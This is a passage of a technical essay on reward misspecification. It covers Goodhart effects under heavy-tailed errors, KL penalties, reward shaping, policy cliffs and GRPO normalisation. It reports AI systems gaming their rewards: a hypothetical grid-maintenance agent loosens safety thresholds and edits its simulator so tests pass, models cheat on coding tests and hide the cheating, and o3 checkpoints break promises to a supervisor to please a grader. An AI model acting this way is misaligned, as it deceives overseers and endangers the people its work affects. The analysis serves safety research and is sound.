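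Li and colleagues trace this to two causes. First, offline algorithms are pessimistic, meaning they assign a low value to actions whose consequences the data doesn't cover, so the learned policy stays in familiar situations for as long as it can. Second, the data had a helpful bias because recording stopped when the robot fell. The longer recordings were therefore mostly the better ones, and a policy had to keep the robot upright to stay within the data.

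The effect was weaker when the bias was missing. In a running task where every recording lasted 1,000 steps, policies trained on wrong rewards usually did no better than the recorded behaviour. In datasets that mixed many styles of behaviour, the algorithms needed a good reward to tell better styles from worse ones. Li and colleagues also warn that a dataset's bias can conflict with what the user wants, in which case even the correct reward would not produce the right behaviour.

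These agents learned from scores, but badly wrong scores often did them little harm because the agents could not search for the behaviour those scores favoured. The danger the argument describes therefore comes from combining a score with a free search. A language model that samples its own replies and trains on their rewards can search freely.

### Picking the highest score

Suppose a designer scores 1,000 options and picks the one with the highest score. Each score is the sum of the option's true value and an error, both drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 3.24, so the top score averages 3.24 × √2, or about 4.6. Value and error contribute equally to the variation in scores, so on average each makes up half of the top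 score, or about 2.3.

Selecting the highest-scoring option creates a bias even though the scoring errors average zero across all the options, because an option is more likely to score highest if its error is large and positive.

Maximising favours overrated options, but that alone does not make it harmful, and the designer here still does well. An option picked at random would have a true value of 0 on average, and the truly best option would have about 3.2. Searching a million options instead of 1,000 raises the winner's score to 6.9 and its true value to 3.4, so both the exaggeration and the true value grow with the search. Even if the errors were twice as large as the differences in value, the winner of 1,000 would score about 7.2 and have a true value of about 1.4.

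With pass-or-fail rewards, the share of passes that are false depends on how hard the task is. If a model solves a problem in 10% of its attempts and gets a wrong answer past the checker in 1%, one pass in eleven is false. On a harder problem, which it solves in 0.1% of attempts while still getting a wrong answer past the checker in 1%, ten passes in eleven are false. The share rises because the model has fewer real successes on the harder problem, even though the checker is no worse.

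### Heavy-tailed errors

The conclusion that selection still helps depends on the shape of the error distribution. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. Financial returns are a standard example, and human height is a standard example of the opposite. The table repeats the selection exercise with heavy-tailed errors that have the same standard deviation as the normal ones. (They follow a Student t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, rescaled.)

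| Number of options | Type of error | Average top score | Average true value of the top scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | normal | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | normal | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| 1,000 | heavy-tailed | 8.3 | 0.65 |
| 1,000,000 | heavy-tailed | 81 | 0.06 |

With heavy-tailed errors, the larger search finds a worse option. If two normal draws add up to 10, each is most likely about 5. But when the error is heavy-tailed, an error of 10 with an ordinary true value is more than 10,000 times as likely as an error and a true value of 5 each. A very high score is then evidence of a very large error and almost no evidence of a high true value.

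*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general versions of both results. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The paper considers the expected true value of options that score above a threshold, as that threshold rises. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected true value falls back to the average for all options. If the error's tail thins out faster than any exponential and true value has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without bound.

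Designers often rely on a KL penalty to keep a policy in the region where the reward is accurate. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, which for a policy P and a reference policy Q is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))

Keeping a policy close to the reference can fail to protect against heavy-tailed errors. In the example above, a policy could behave like the reference 99% of the time and choose options with errors above 1,000 the other 1%. This would raise the average score by about 15 with a divergence of only 0.17 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Choosing options with errors above 100,000 once in 10,000 attempts would give the same gain with a divergence of 0.003 nats. The average true value would not change in either case. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, there are policies with arbitrarily high average reward and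 arbitrarily small divergence from the reference.

A training run might not find such a policy. Kwa and colleagues describe these policies as one family of high-scoring policies among others, and they think it more likely that reward and divergence would grow together, possibly with real improvement. They also show that when value and error are independent and both light-tailed, loosening the penalty keeps raising the average true value. In the example with normal distributions, the best policy under a penalty of strength β raises that average by 1/β.

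They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, which predict people's preferences. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 sequences from a chat model. Most scores followed a roughly normal curve, though one set was ambiguous. An adversarial search for high-scoring inputs also found little to exploit. Its best input was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would take about 13 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. These results are reassuring about those two models, but the search covered a tiny fraction of possible inputs, and light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them.

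Light-tailed errors are not enough if the size of the error depends on the true value. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the score is correct on average at every true value. Options with true values between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other options have no error. A very high score then almost always belongs to a mediocre option with a large positive error. As the score threshold rises, the expected true value of the options above it levels off at 1, the top of the noisy range. (The paper gives the limit as 0, which doesn't affect the point.) A reward model that scored excellent and terrible replies accurately but ordinary ones poorly would have this flaw.

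Capping the reward removes heavy tails, and a pass-or-fail reward is already capped. But a cap can itself be a misspecification. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no incentive to account for very large gains or losses if its reward were capped.

### Errors that look like success

A wrong label is often easy to find. If 999 labels follow a pattern and one breaks it, the predictions of a model that has learned the pattern will keep differing from the odd label, and the designer can find it by looking for examples whose loss stays high. A reward that is too high is harder to notice, because the learner produces more of the over-rewarded behaviour, the average score rises, and the training curve looks as it would if the model were improving. A reward that is too low may be even harder to spot, because the learner stops producing the behaviour and the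 designer rarely sees it again.

Very large scoring errors are easier to notice. A designer who knew that true values rarely exceed 5 would distrust a score of 81, but not a mistaken score of 4.6. A checker that returns only pass or fail can't produce an implausible score. Capping a reward therefore removes the most dangerous incentive, but also the clearest sign that the score is wrong.

Anyone who reads the fraudulent program will notice that it only prints the expected outputs. But detecting the mistake requires a source of information besides the score, such as a human reader or hidden tests, and it works best if that source played no part in training.

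### How much information a safe reward needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much a designer would have to tell an extremely capable agent to make its proxy reward safe. In one example, a coding agent maintains a power grid's software and is rewarded for keeping outages few and passing periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then modifies the simulator so that the code keeps passing the tests. The proxy reward is high, but the grid is at serious risk of a catastrophic blackout.

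In Marklund and colleagues' model, the true reward r* gives each outcome a value between −1 and 1. The agent does not know r* and instead has a proxy r̂, which the designer writes without knowing which environment the agent will face. The agent knows that environment completely and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Both rewards depend only on the outcome, not on how the agent brought it about. Marklund and colleagues call such objectives consequentialist.

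The mutual information I(r*; r̂) measures how much information the proxy carries about the true reward. It is the average number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. If the designer conveys preferences in a message of fixed length, such as a file of human choices between pairs of outcomes, the message must be at least I(r*; r̂) bits long.

They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V† between two values, V₀ and V̄. V₀ is the best value achievable by a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the designer's wishes. For example, a humanoid robot run by an untrained neural network would fall over and lie there, useless but harmless. V̄ is the value that results when the fully capable agent maximises a reward function that contains no information about r*. For example, a superintelligent robot maximising an arbitrary function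 of its camera images might rearrange the world into something nobody wants.

Random behaviour is safe in this model because extreme outcomes are so hard to reach that only a competent agent reaches them. The model assumes this, and the theorem does not prove it. Marklund and colleagues support the assumption with examples such as the fallen robot. Their result is uninformative where V₀ is not well above V̄.

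Their main theorem states that if the agent's performance is at least V†, then

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × d(V†, V̄ + σ̄/2)

Here p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome if it tried, averaged over possible environments, for the outcome where this average is highest. The symbol σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward when the agent maximises the uninformative reward function. The function d(a, b) = a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b)) is the KL divergence, in bits, between two coins that land heads with probabilities a and b. The theorem requires the true rewards of different outcomes to be independent draws from one distribution, and to be independent of what the environment makes attainable.

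A simplified case shows where the two factors come from. Suppose one outcome in 1,000 is safe, and the outcomes are divided at random into 1,000 groups, only one of which the agent will be able to reach. The designer doesn't know which group that will be, so the outcome the proxy scores highest in each group needs a good chance of being safe. Making that chance one half takes about 4 bits per group, or about 4,000 bits in total. A designer who knew the reachable group in advance would need only about 4 bits.

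If the chance of reaching any given outcome were one in a billion, the same calculation would require 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. That is far more than the 320,000 bits of reward in the mathematics run described earlier, but much less than the 30 trillion bits a model would get from pre-training on ten trillion tokens at 3 bits each, though only some of those bits concern what people want. Marklund and colleagues use a different estimate and reach a prohibitive figure. An outcome for the coding agent is a whole future history of prompts, data and logs, so specifying one might take terabytes, and the designer might need to specify millions or billions of them as contingencies. These figures are illustrative guesses, and how much the theorem matters in practice depends on them.

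It also depends on rewards being independent across outcomes, so learning that one outcome is bad gives the agent no information about a nearly identical one. Trained reward models do generalise, though imperfectly. A second theorem allows for this by sorting outcomes into cells, with perfect generalisation inside a cell and none between cells. The bound keeps its form, but p now refers to the most reachable cell. Marklund and colleagues argue that similar outcomes tend to be reachable in the same environments, so p hardly changes. That seems doubtful for broad cells. If the agent could reach even one cell, such as "the agent does nothing and the grid runs as before", in almost any environment, p would be close to 1 and the bound would shrink to the bits needed to pick out one safe cell.

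Their third result concerns limits on capability. Instead of maximising the proxy outright, the agent now chooses a probability distribution P over policies that maximises

λ × (expected proxy reward) − KL(P‖P₀)

where P₀ spreads its probability evenly over the best uninformed policies and λ sets how hard the agent optimises. For any budget of bits, however small, some proxy within the budget and some value of λ give a better result than V₀. The only condition, apart from finite sets of policies and outcomes, is that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in true value. Marklund and colleagues call this Goldilocks' Law. It guarantees that a suitable proxy and a suitable λ exist, but not that a designer can find them, and it doesn't show that a given flawed proxy becomes useful at low λ. Penalising divergence from a pre-trained model and stopping training early are rough practical versions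 of the same idea.

Trained systems fit the model only loosely. They have incomplete information about their environment and don't find the best policy for their reward, and developers often freeze their parameters before release. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that a frozen system isn't explicitly optimising an objective while in use, and leave open when such systems are safe. Their theory also doesn't cover designers who update the reward as they watch the agent act, although Marklund and colleagues suggest such updating as a remedy.

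### Whether training produces a reward maximiser

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, questions whether training tends to produce a reward maximiser. Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that policy gradient methods use reward only to strengthen the computations that led to it. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens whatever makes the robot recognise rubbish, approach it and pick it up. The robot may later work out that the button causes its training updates, but it has no particular reason to seize the button, because thoughts about the button never led to reward.

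Turner uses "reward optimizer" for an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward, and does not expect ordinary training to produce one. Training selects for high reward, but that doesn't settle whether it produces reward optimizers, because it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies high reward. Evolution, for example, selected humans for genetic fitness but did not produce people whose aim in life is to maximise it.

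A reply in the forum discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target* offers a counterexample. A simple network with no inputs learns to choose between two levers, where only the left one gives a reward. If the levers swap after training ends, the network keeps pulling left, much as Turner would predict. A network with memory that receives its past rewards as input can learn to adapt under the same training method. After a swap, it pulls the wrong lever perhaps five times and then switches, with no further change to its weights. In this case, policy gradient training has produced a policy that itself tracks reward. The example leaves open whether the network would choose reward over the task, because the task here is to get the reward.

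Turner acknowledged in a note added in 2025 that language models weaken the original argument in another way. These models learn the concept of reward during pre-training, so reinforcement learning can strengthen reasoning about reward from the start.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides experimental evidence that this happens. Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether a model follows what it believes an automatic grader rewards when its developers want something else. Because a capable model may recognise a test if the prompt states the grader's preference, they instead trained two copies of each model on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded completing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other's, these preferences were reversed. Both copies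 then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

The models were checkpoints (saved stages) from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. The figures for an early checkpoint were 40% and 24%. The gap due to beliefs about the grader grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Tests with neutral coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, showed a similar upward trend on average, though its strength varied between tasks.

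This falls short of a reward optimizer in Turner's sense, because the model broke its promise in order to finish the task, not to get reward without doing it. The method also doesn't distinguish a model that pursues approval for its own sake from one that uses approval to get something else. And both sets of documents had the side effect of making the early checkpoint break its promise less often than before. Still, in this run, more reinforcement learning made behaviour depend more on what the model believed about its reward.

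Most of the argument about specification errors still holds even if Turner is right, because it concerns the behaviour that training strengthens, not the goal behind it. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* gives the example of a coding agent that earns reward for passing tests, some of which are wrong. An agent that cares only about passing the correct tests loses reward on the wrong ones, so it earns less than an agent that wants reward or one with a patchwork of habits that includes satisfying wrong tests. When the reward is flawed, the motivations the designer intended generally don't earn the most reward, so training puts them at a disadvantage.

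A behaviour that would score highest isn't necessarily one that the trained system will adopt, because a loophole that no attempt hits has no effect on the updates. The risk from a faulty reward therefore depends on what the starting model tends to try, how many attempts it makes, and how it generalises from the loopholes it finds. The theorem of Marklund and colleagues assumes an agent that finds the best policy for its proxy wherever that policy lies, so Turner's objection greatly limits how directly the theorem applies to current systems. The selection example doesn't depend on that assumption, since it needs only a batch of attempts and a rule that favours higher scores.

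## How much the learned policy changes when the reward changes

A flawed reward favours the wrong behaviour whenever that behaviour scores higher, but this does not determine how large the flaw has to be. The claim that reinforcement learning is sensitive to the exact reward can mean that a small change in the reward greatly lowers the true reward the designer gets, or that it changes what the learner does. The second can be true without the first, because behaviour can change with little loss of true reward. Some changes to the reward, including very large ones, have neither effect.

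### Changes that leave the best policy alone

Doubling every reward doubles the return of every policy, so the best policy stays the best. The same holds for multiplication by any positive number. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified another harmless change while studying reward shaping, the practice of adding bonuses for progress so that a learner doesn't have to stumble on a distant goal by luck. Let Φ, the potential, be any function that assigns a number to each state. The designer may replace the reward R for moving from state s to state s′ by action a with

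R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole path s₀, s₁, s₂, …, the discounted bonuses add up to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = −Φ(s₀)

In the return, every potential except the first appears twice with opposite signs and cancels, provided that Φ is bounded and is zero wherever the task ends. The learner can't change where it started, so the bonuses shift the return of every policy by the same amount.

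Other bonuses can change the best policy. Suppose a robot stands ten squares from a goal worth 10 points, with γ = 0.99, and the designer adds 1 point for each step towards the goal. Walking straight to the goal earns about 18.7 points after discounting. Stepping forward and back forever earns 1 point every second step, or about 50 in total, so the best policy never reaches the goal.

Setting the potential to minus the distance from the goal fixes this. The first step forward now earns a bonus of 1.09, and the step back earns a penalty of 0.9. After discounting, the bonuses total exactly 10 points whether the agent paces forever or walks straight to the goal. Only walking to the goal also earns the 10 points for reaching it, so that is the better policy.

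Course slides from Brown University (2024) describe two failures caused by bonus rewards. A bonus for keeping a bicycle balanced can lead the learner to ride in circles, because turning towards the destination risks a fall. In robot soccer, a bonus for getting the ball can outweigh the reward for scoring. Ng and colleagues traced several well-known shaping bugs to bonuses that were not based on a potential function. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any such bonus can change the best policy.

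Even a constant bonus can change the optimal policy. In a task that never ends, adding 1 point at every step corresponds to a constant potential and does not change the policy. If the task ends when a robot falls over, the same bonus favours staying upright, and if the task ends on success, it favours delaying success.

The rule also applies to text. A designer could give a language model 0.2 points for writing a plan before its program, then take them back when the model finishes. The model would receive feedback earlier, but the ranking of complete replies would not change. In the four-reply example, the model keeps the 0.05 bonus for fast programs, so that bonus can change the ranking.

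Many learners keep Q-values, which are estimates of the total reward that follows each action in each state. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proves that a learner receiving potential-based bonuses makes the same updates as one that receives no bonuses but starts with the potential added to its Q-values. A potential therefore works like an initial guess about which states are good. The guess can't change which policy is best, but a bad guess can delay the learner in finding that policy, and training may stop before it does.

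Potential-based rewards may help more by reducing the need for careful tuning than by speeding up learning. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared them with ordinary bonuses on a humanoid robot and found that they sped up learning only marginally but were much less sensitive to the size of the bonus.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) lists every change to the reward that preserves the ranking of all policies in a given environment. These are positive scaling, potential-based shaping, and changes that keep the average reward for each action in each state the same, such as replacing a guaranteed 1 point with an even chance of 0 or 2. Any other change reverses the order of at least two policies, or creates or breaks a tie between them. But most designers care only about the top of the ranking. Lowering the reward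 for a wrong program from 0 to −1, for example, changes the ranking of bad policies but not which policy is best.

### What a small error costs

Suppose the proxy reward and the true reward differ by at most ε at every step, whatever the learner does. The return of any fixed policy then differs between the two by at most ε + γε + γ²ε + …, which equals ε/(1 − γ). Write J for the true return and Ĵ for the proxy return, and let π* be the best policy under the true reward and π̂ the best under the proxy. Then

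J(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π̂) − ε/(1 − γ) ≥ Ĵ(π*) − ε/(1 − γ) ≥ J(π*) − 2ε/(1 − γ)

The middle step holds because π̂ is the best policy under the proxy. Optimising the proxy perfectly therefore loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ) in true return. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, with γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the loss is at most 2 out of a maximum return of 100.

No better bound is possible in general. Suppose one action is truly worth 0.52 per step and another 0.50, but the proxy gives both 0.51. A learner that always picks the second action is optimal under the proxy but loses 0.02 of true reward per step, which adds up to exactly 2.

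This result goes against a strong version of the sensitivity claim. Small errors in the reward can't lead to a disaster if they are small for every possible behaviour and the true reward fully reflects how bad the disaster is. The four-reply example is consistent with this, even though a bonus of 0.05 makes a fraudulent program the best-scoring reply. The program has a true reward of 0 and a proxy reward of 1.05, so ε is 1.05 and the bound allows the designer to lose everything. Most of that error is the 1 point the checker gives the program for passing the tests. The bonus only breaks a tie between two replies.

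Comparing 2 with 100 also makes sense only if the true returns of the available policies differ by about 100. If every policy the learner could plausibly adopt has a true return between 95 and 97, a loss of 2 could be the whole difference between the best and the worst.

### Why behaviour can still jump

Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, studies how the best policy changes when the reward changes. The analysis uses the optimal Q-values, Q*(s, a), which give the total reward for taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. If no reward changes by more than ε, no value of Q* changes by more than ε/(1 − γ), so the values respond smoothly. But the best policy picks the action with the highest value, and this choice can change abruptly.

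Suppose two actions have exactly the same value and the learner takes the first. Raising the value of the second by one millionth makes it the only best action, so the optimal policy switches to it. Xu proves that this can happen at every such tie. He raises the value of one tied action by ε, then works backwards to the reward function that would produce the new values. That function differs from the original by at most (1 + γ)ε, so an arbitrarily small change in the reward can switch the policy.

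Choosing at random among tied actions doesn't prevent the jump. If ten actions tie and the policy gives each a probability of 10%, a tiny bonus for one of them raises its probability to 100%.

A small enough change in the reward doesn't change the policy in states where no actions tie for best. If the best action in a state beats the next best by δ in Q*, and the reward changes by at most ε, each value moves by at most ε/(1 − γ), so the best action stays the same as long as 2ε/(1 − γ) is less than δ. With δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the change must be less than 0.0005 per step. The tolerance shrinks as the learner looks further ahead, because small changes add up over more steps.

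How much jumps matter in practice depends on how common ties are. In *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders*, a paper on agents that adapt to new rewards or physical conditions, Ingebrand, Zhang and Topcu (2024) observe that the best policy usually changes gradually, with occasional jumps. This is to be expected when rewards vary continuously, because two actions then rarely have exactly the same value. A pass-or-fail reward produces ties by design, since every program that passes the tests earns 1 point regardless of its length, its readability or whether it cheats. Xu makes the same point about rewards for correct final answers, which give equal credit to every line of reasoning that reaches them.

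A jump between tied actions is harmless if the reward is correct, because the actions are then equally good, but it does harm when the reward omits something the designer cares about. Xu writes the true reward as the training reward plus a missing part, and shows that a policy can be optimal for the training reward while passing up actions that score equally well on it and better on the missing part. Xu calls such a policy a "clever slacker". For example, a reward for correct answers alone doesn't favor a correct answer in the requested format over one in another format.

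Designers can also use ties deliberately. Xu's example is a method by Aggarwal and Welleck, which rewards correct answers and subtracts 0.0003 points for each token by which the reasoning misses a requested length. Among equally correct answers, the one closest to that length gets the highest reward. But an answer that misses by 1,000 tokens loses 0.3 points, so when reasoning runs long, the penalty can do more than break ties. A learner could accept a somewhat lower chance of being correct in order to hit the requested length.

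Xu then uses the theory to explain several known failures of language models, including cheating on coding tests and hiding the cheating once training penalises visible signs of it. The explanations are plausible, but they are interpretations of earlier experiments that did not measure how much the reward had changed. Xu concedes this for the penalty on visible cheating.

In another of these cases, reinforcement learning on reasoning problems raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 13.6% to 28.4%, while the share of answers that met all of the user's constraints fell from 16.0% to 10.5%. An incomplete reward explains the decline, but the policy need not have changed suddenly, because gradual neglect of an unrewarded skill would produce the same figures.

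Xu also ran a more direct test, training a 72-billion-parameter model with separate reward models for safety, human values and general quality. Slightly modifying the safety reward model led to large shifts on several safety and values benchmarks, as did removing about 200 ambiguous prompts from the training data. But the paper does not measure how much the two safety reward models differ, and it does not report repeat runs with the same rewards, so some of the shift could be ordinary variation between runs. Xu acknowledges that random noise in training can push a policy between strategies that earn nearly the same reward, and that the theory still lacks a systematic test.

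### Errors that are small on average

The bound of 2ε/(1 − γ) holds only if the error is small for every possible behaviour. Designers usually know only the average error on a sample of test cases, which gives a much weaker guarantee.

In the four-reply example, if A's true reward is counted as 1, the checker is right about A, B and C and wrong by 1.05 about D. The starting model produces D 1% of the time, so the average error on its replies is 0.0105. The policy that scores best on the proxy always gives D and loses the full 1 point. If the error were at most 0.0105 on every reply, optimising the proxy could lose at most 0.021 per reply. If D appeared once in a million replies, the average error would be about one millionth, but the best-scoring policy would be the same, so no average error above zero is low enough to rule out this loss.

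The average error measured on the starting model's replies limits the average error for policies that stay close to that model. If a policy gives no reply more than C times as often as the starting model did, its average error is at most C times the measured average. A policy that at most doubles the frequency of any reply therefore has an average error of at most 0.021. A policy that always gives D has C = 100, which allows an error of 1.05. Testing the reward model again on the trained policy's replies would reveal such an error, but the designer would need new correct judgments each time the policy changed.

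As the example with heavy-tailed errors showed, a KL penalty doesn't put a ceiling on C.

The Euclidean distance between two reward functions, the square root of the summed squared differences, is also a poor guide to how much the policy changes. Skalse and Abate point out that it can be enormous for two rewards that rank all policies identically, because multiplying a reward by a million changes no ranking. It can also be tiny for two rewards that rank all policies in opposite orders. Suppose one reward gives 0.01 to the first of two actions and 0 to the second, and the other reward reverses these values. They differ by only 0.01 on each action, but the best choice under one is the worst under the other. This is consistent with the earlier bound, because each wrong choice loses only 0.01.

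Skalse and Abate use a measure that avoids both problems. It first removes any part of each reward that could have come from shaping or from a redistribution with the same average. It then rescales both rewards to the same length and takes half the distance between them. The result is 0 when the two rewards rank all policies identically and 1 when one reward is the negative of the other.

If we treat the four replies as four actions in a single state, the flawed checker is about 0.47 from the true reward. Without the bonus for speed, it would be 0.46 away. The two versions of the checker are only 0.02 apart, although one makes D the unique best reply and the other leaves A and D tied. By this measure, nearly all of the error comes from the checker's failure to tell a fraudulent program from a real one, so a designer who responded to the fraud by adjusting the bonus would leave most of the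 error in place.

### Group normalisation enlarges small differences

In the cases so far, a learner responds faster to a larger difference in reward. With raw rewards, a difference of 0.05 has a twentieth of the effect of a difference of 1. A common way of training language models removes this proportionality.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) uses the group-mean baseline described earlier and adds one more step. The result, called the advantage, takes the place of the reward in the policy gradient step. As Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, set it out, the advantage of reply i is

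A_i = (R_i − μ)/σ

where μ is the mean reward in the group and σ is the standard deviation. The added step is the division by σ.

Suppose eight replies all pass and one of them also earns a bonus b. The mean rises by b/8, so the favoured reply is 7b/8 above the mean and each of the others is b/8 below it. The standard deviation is

σ = √[((7b/8)² + 7(b/8)²)/8] = b√7/8

The favoured reply therefore has an advantage of (7b/8)/(b√7/8) = √7, or about 2.6. The bonus cancels out, so the advantage is the same for a bonus of 0.5 and a bonus of 0.005. *Save Your Saturated Data (2026)* divides by one less than the number of replies when computing the standard deviation. This gives an advantage of about 2.5, which also doesn't depend on the bonus.

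In a group of eight, dividing by the standard deviation, σ, gives a reply that alone earns a bonus of 0.05 the same advantage as a reply that alone is correct. Without this division, their advantages would be 0.044 and 0.875. According to a calculation in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning (2025)*, normalisation enlarges the advantage of a single success in a group of eight nearly threefold. The same calculation gives a factor of 60 for the bonus of 0.05.

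This effect has a lower limit because implementations add a small constant to σ to avoid dividing by zero. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a constant of 0.0001. With that constant, the advantage falls to half of √7 when the bonus is about 0.0003, and shrinks towards zero for smaller bonuses.

Small bonuses gain influence late in training. Once a model passes almost every time, most groups are unanimous, meaning that their replies all pass or all fail, and a unanimous group produces no update. If a bonus for speed, length or format separates the replies, the same group produces a full-sized update. Bay and Yearick calculate that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded success rates. A trivial bonus could determine the direction of learning in many of those groups.

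In the four-reply example, a model that gives A 99% of the time and D 1% has an expected step towards D of only 0.0005 with raw rewards. Normalising rewards in groups of eight raises this to about 0.026, so D takes over about 50 times faster. The change is still gradual because most groups contain no D. With normalisation, making the bonus ten times smaller would hardly slow the change.

Experiments suggest this enlargement can harm training but often doesn't. Li, Jiang and colleagues trained models to recommend films, books and music in response to requests on Reddit. In one version, the reward for a title was the share of people answering the request who had suggested it. If only one list in a group names a suggested title at a given position, normalisation gives that list the same advantage whether one person in 40 suggested the title or all 40 did. Training with this reward broke down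 on a Llama model, but on a Qwen model, with an added control on list length, it worked about as well as training with a pass-or-fail reward. The researchers therefore describe the 40-fold enlargement as a worst case, not a typical outcome. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the length control from that of the model.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, tested the effect of dividing by σ. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a reward model's scores, which are noisy and often close together. Dropping the division raised the trained model's win rate from 48.7% to 52.6% on a general benchmark and from 61.1% to 68.1% on a creative writing benchmark, as judged by another language model. It made little difference on mathematics problems with exact pass-or-fail rewards. This fits their explanation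 that normalisation turns small, noisy differences between replies into large updates, since pass-or-fail rewards without a bonus have no small differences to enlarge.

### What a KL penalty smooths, and what it costs

A KL penalty makes the best policy respond gradually to changes in the reward. At the optimal policy π, r(x) − β log(π(x)/Q(x)) must be equal for all replies. Here r(x) is the reward for reply x, Q is the reference policy and β is the weight on the penalty. If the values differed, moving a little probability from a reply with a lower value to one with a higher value would improve the penalised average. The best policy is therefore proportional to Q(x)exp(r(x)/β).

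In the four-reply example, the odds of D against A become

(0.01/0.30) × exp(0.05/β)

The first factor reflects how much rarer D was at the start, and the second reflects the bonus. The odds are about 0.055 at β = 0.1 and about 5 at β = 0.01. The two replies are equally likely when β is about 0.015. The table shows the best policy for several values of β.

| β | A (correct) | D (fools the checker) | B or C (wrong) |
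|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 2% | 45% |
| 0.2 | 94% | 4% | 1.5% |
| 0.1 | 95% | 5% | 0.01% |
| 0.05 | 92% | 8% | under 0.01% |
| 0.02 | 71% | 29% | under 0.01% |
| 0.01 | 17% | 83% | under 0.01% |

Without a penalty, the best policy switches from A to D as soon as D's reward exceeds A's, whereas with a penalty the probability of D changes smoothly. But a penalty strong enough to limit the effect of a faulty bonus also limits the effect of correct rewards. At β = 1, the model still gives a wrong program 45% of the time. A designer who knew the true reward could choose a β between 0.1 and 0.2 and get a correct program about 95% of the time. A designer who has only the proxy's scores can't find that range, because the average proxy reward keeps rising as β falls.

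With a penalty, the scale of the reward also matters. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving β, so rescaling that would be harmless without a penalty can move a model from the safe part of the table to the unsafe part.

The penalty also preserves the faults of the reference policy. If A and D swapped starting probabilities, D would be about 49 times as likely as A at β = 0.1. If the starting model were equally likely to give either reply, no value of β would make A more likely than D.

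Xu analyses a related method, entropy regularisation, which adds a bonus to the reward when the policy spreads its probability over many actions. If the bonus has weight α and the discount factor is γ, changing the reward by at most ε shifts at most ε/(2α(1 − γ)) of the probability in any state. For a single reply (γ = 0) with α = 0.1, a change of 0.05 shifts at most 25% of the probability. Over a long task with γ = 0.99, keeping that 25% limit would require α = 10. Choosing evenly between two actions would then add a bonus of 6.9 per step, while the task's own rewards never exceed 1.

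Entropy regularisation makes behaviour stable but not necessarily correct. It has no reference policy, so the odds of D against A are exp(0.05/α), and D is always more likely than A. Xu describes the drawback: the policy acts less decisively and gives some probability to answers slightly worse than the best, which may include subtly fabricated ones if the reward barely penalises them.

Group normalisation can undo the protection from a KL penalty. Suppose training has eliminated B and C, so that groups of eight contain only A and D. The pull towards D no longer depends on the size of the bonus, and for any mixture of the two replies it is at least as strong as the pull from a raw reward difference of 1.8. At β = 0.1, the penalty would balance this pull only when D was more than a million times as likely as A. With raw rewards, the same penalty would have kept D at 5%. Training might well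 end before that point, but a designer who chose β based on the size of the bonus would have badly underestimated the risk.

Xu's experiment with the modified safety reward used groups of eight, group normalisation and a KL coefficient of only 0.001. The large shifts in behaviour may therefore be due as much to the training method as to ties in the reward.

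## Evidence from misspecified rewards

We can easily calculate the designer's loss in the four-reply example because we know both the true reward and the flaw. Someone who writes a reward for a real task knows neither, and can only ask whether training on the proxy could do harm.

### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of this danger. A proxy is hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. Write J₁ for the expected return under the proxy and J₂ for the expected return under the true reward. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ with

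J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

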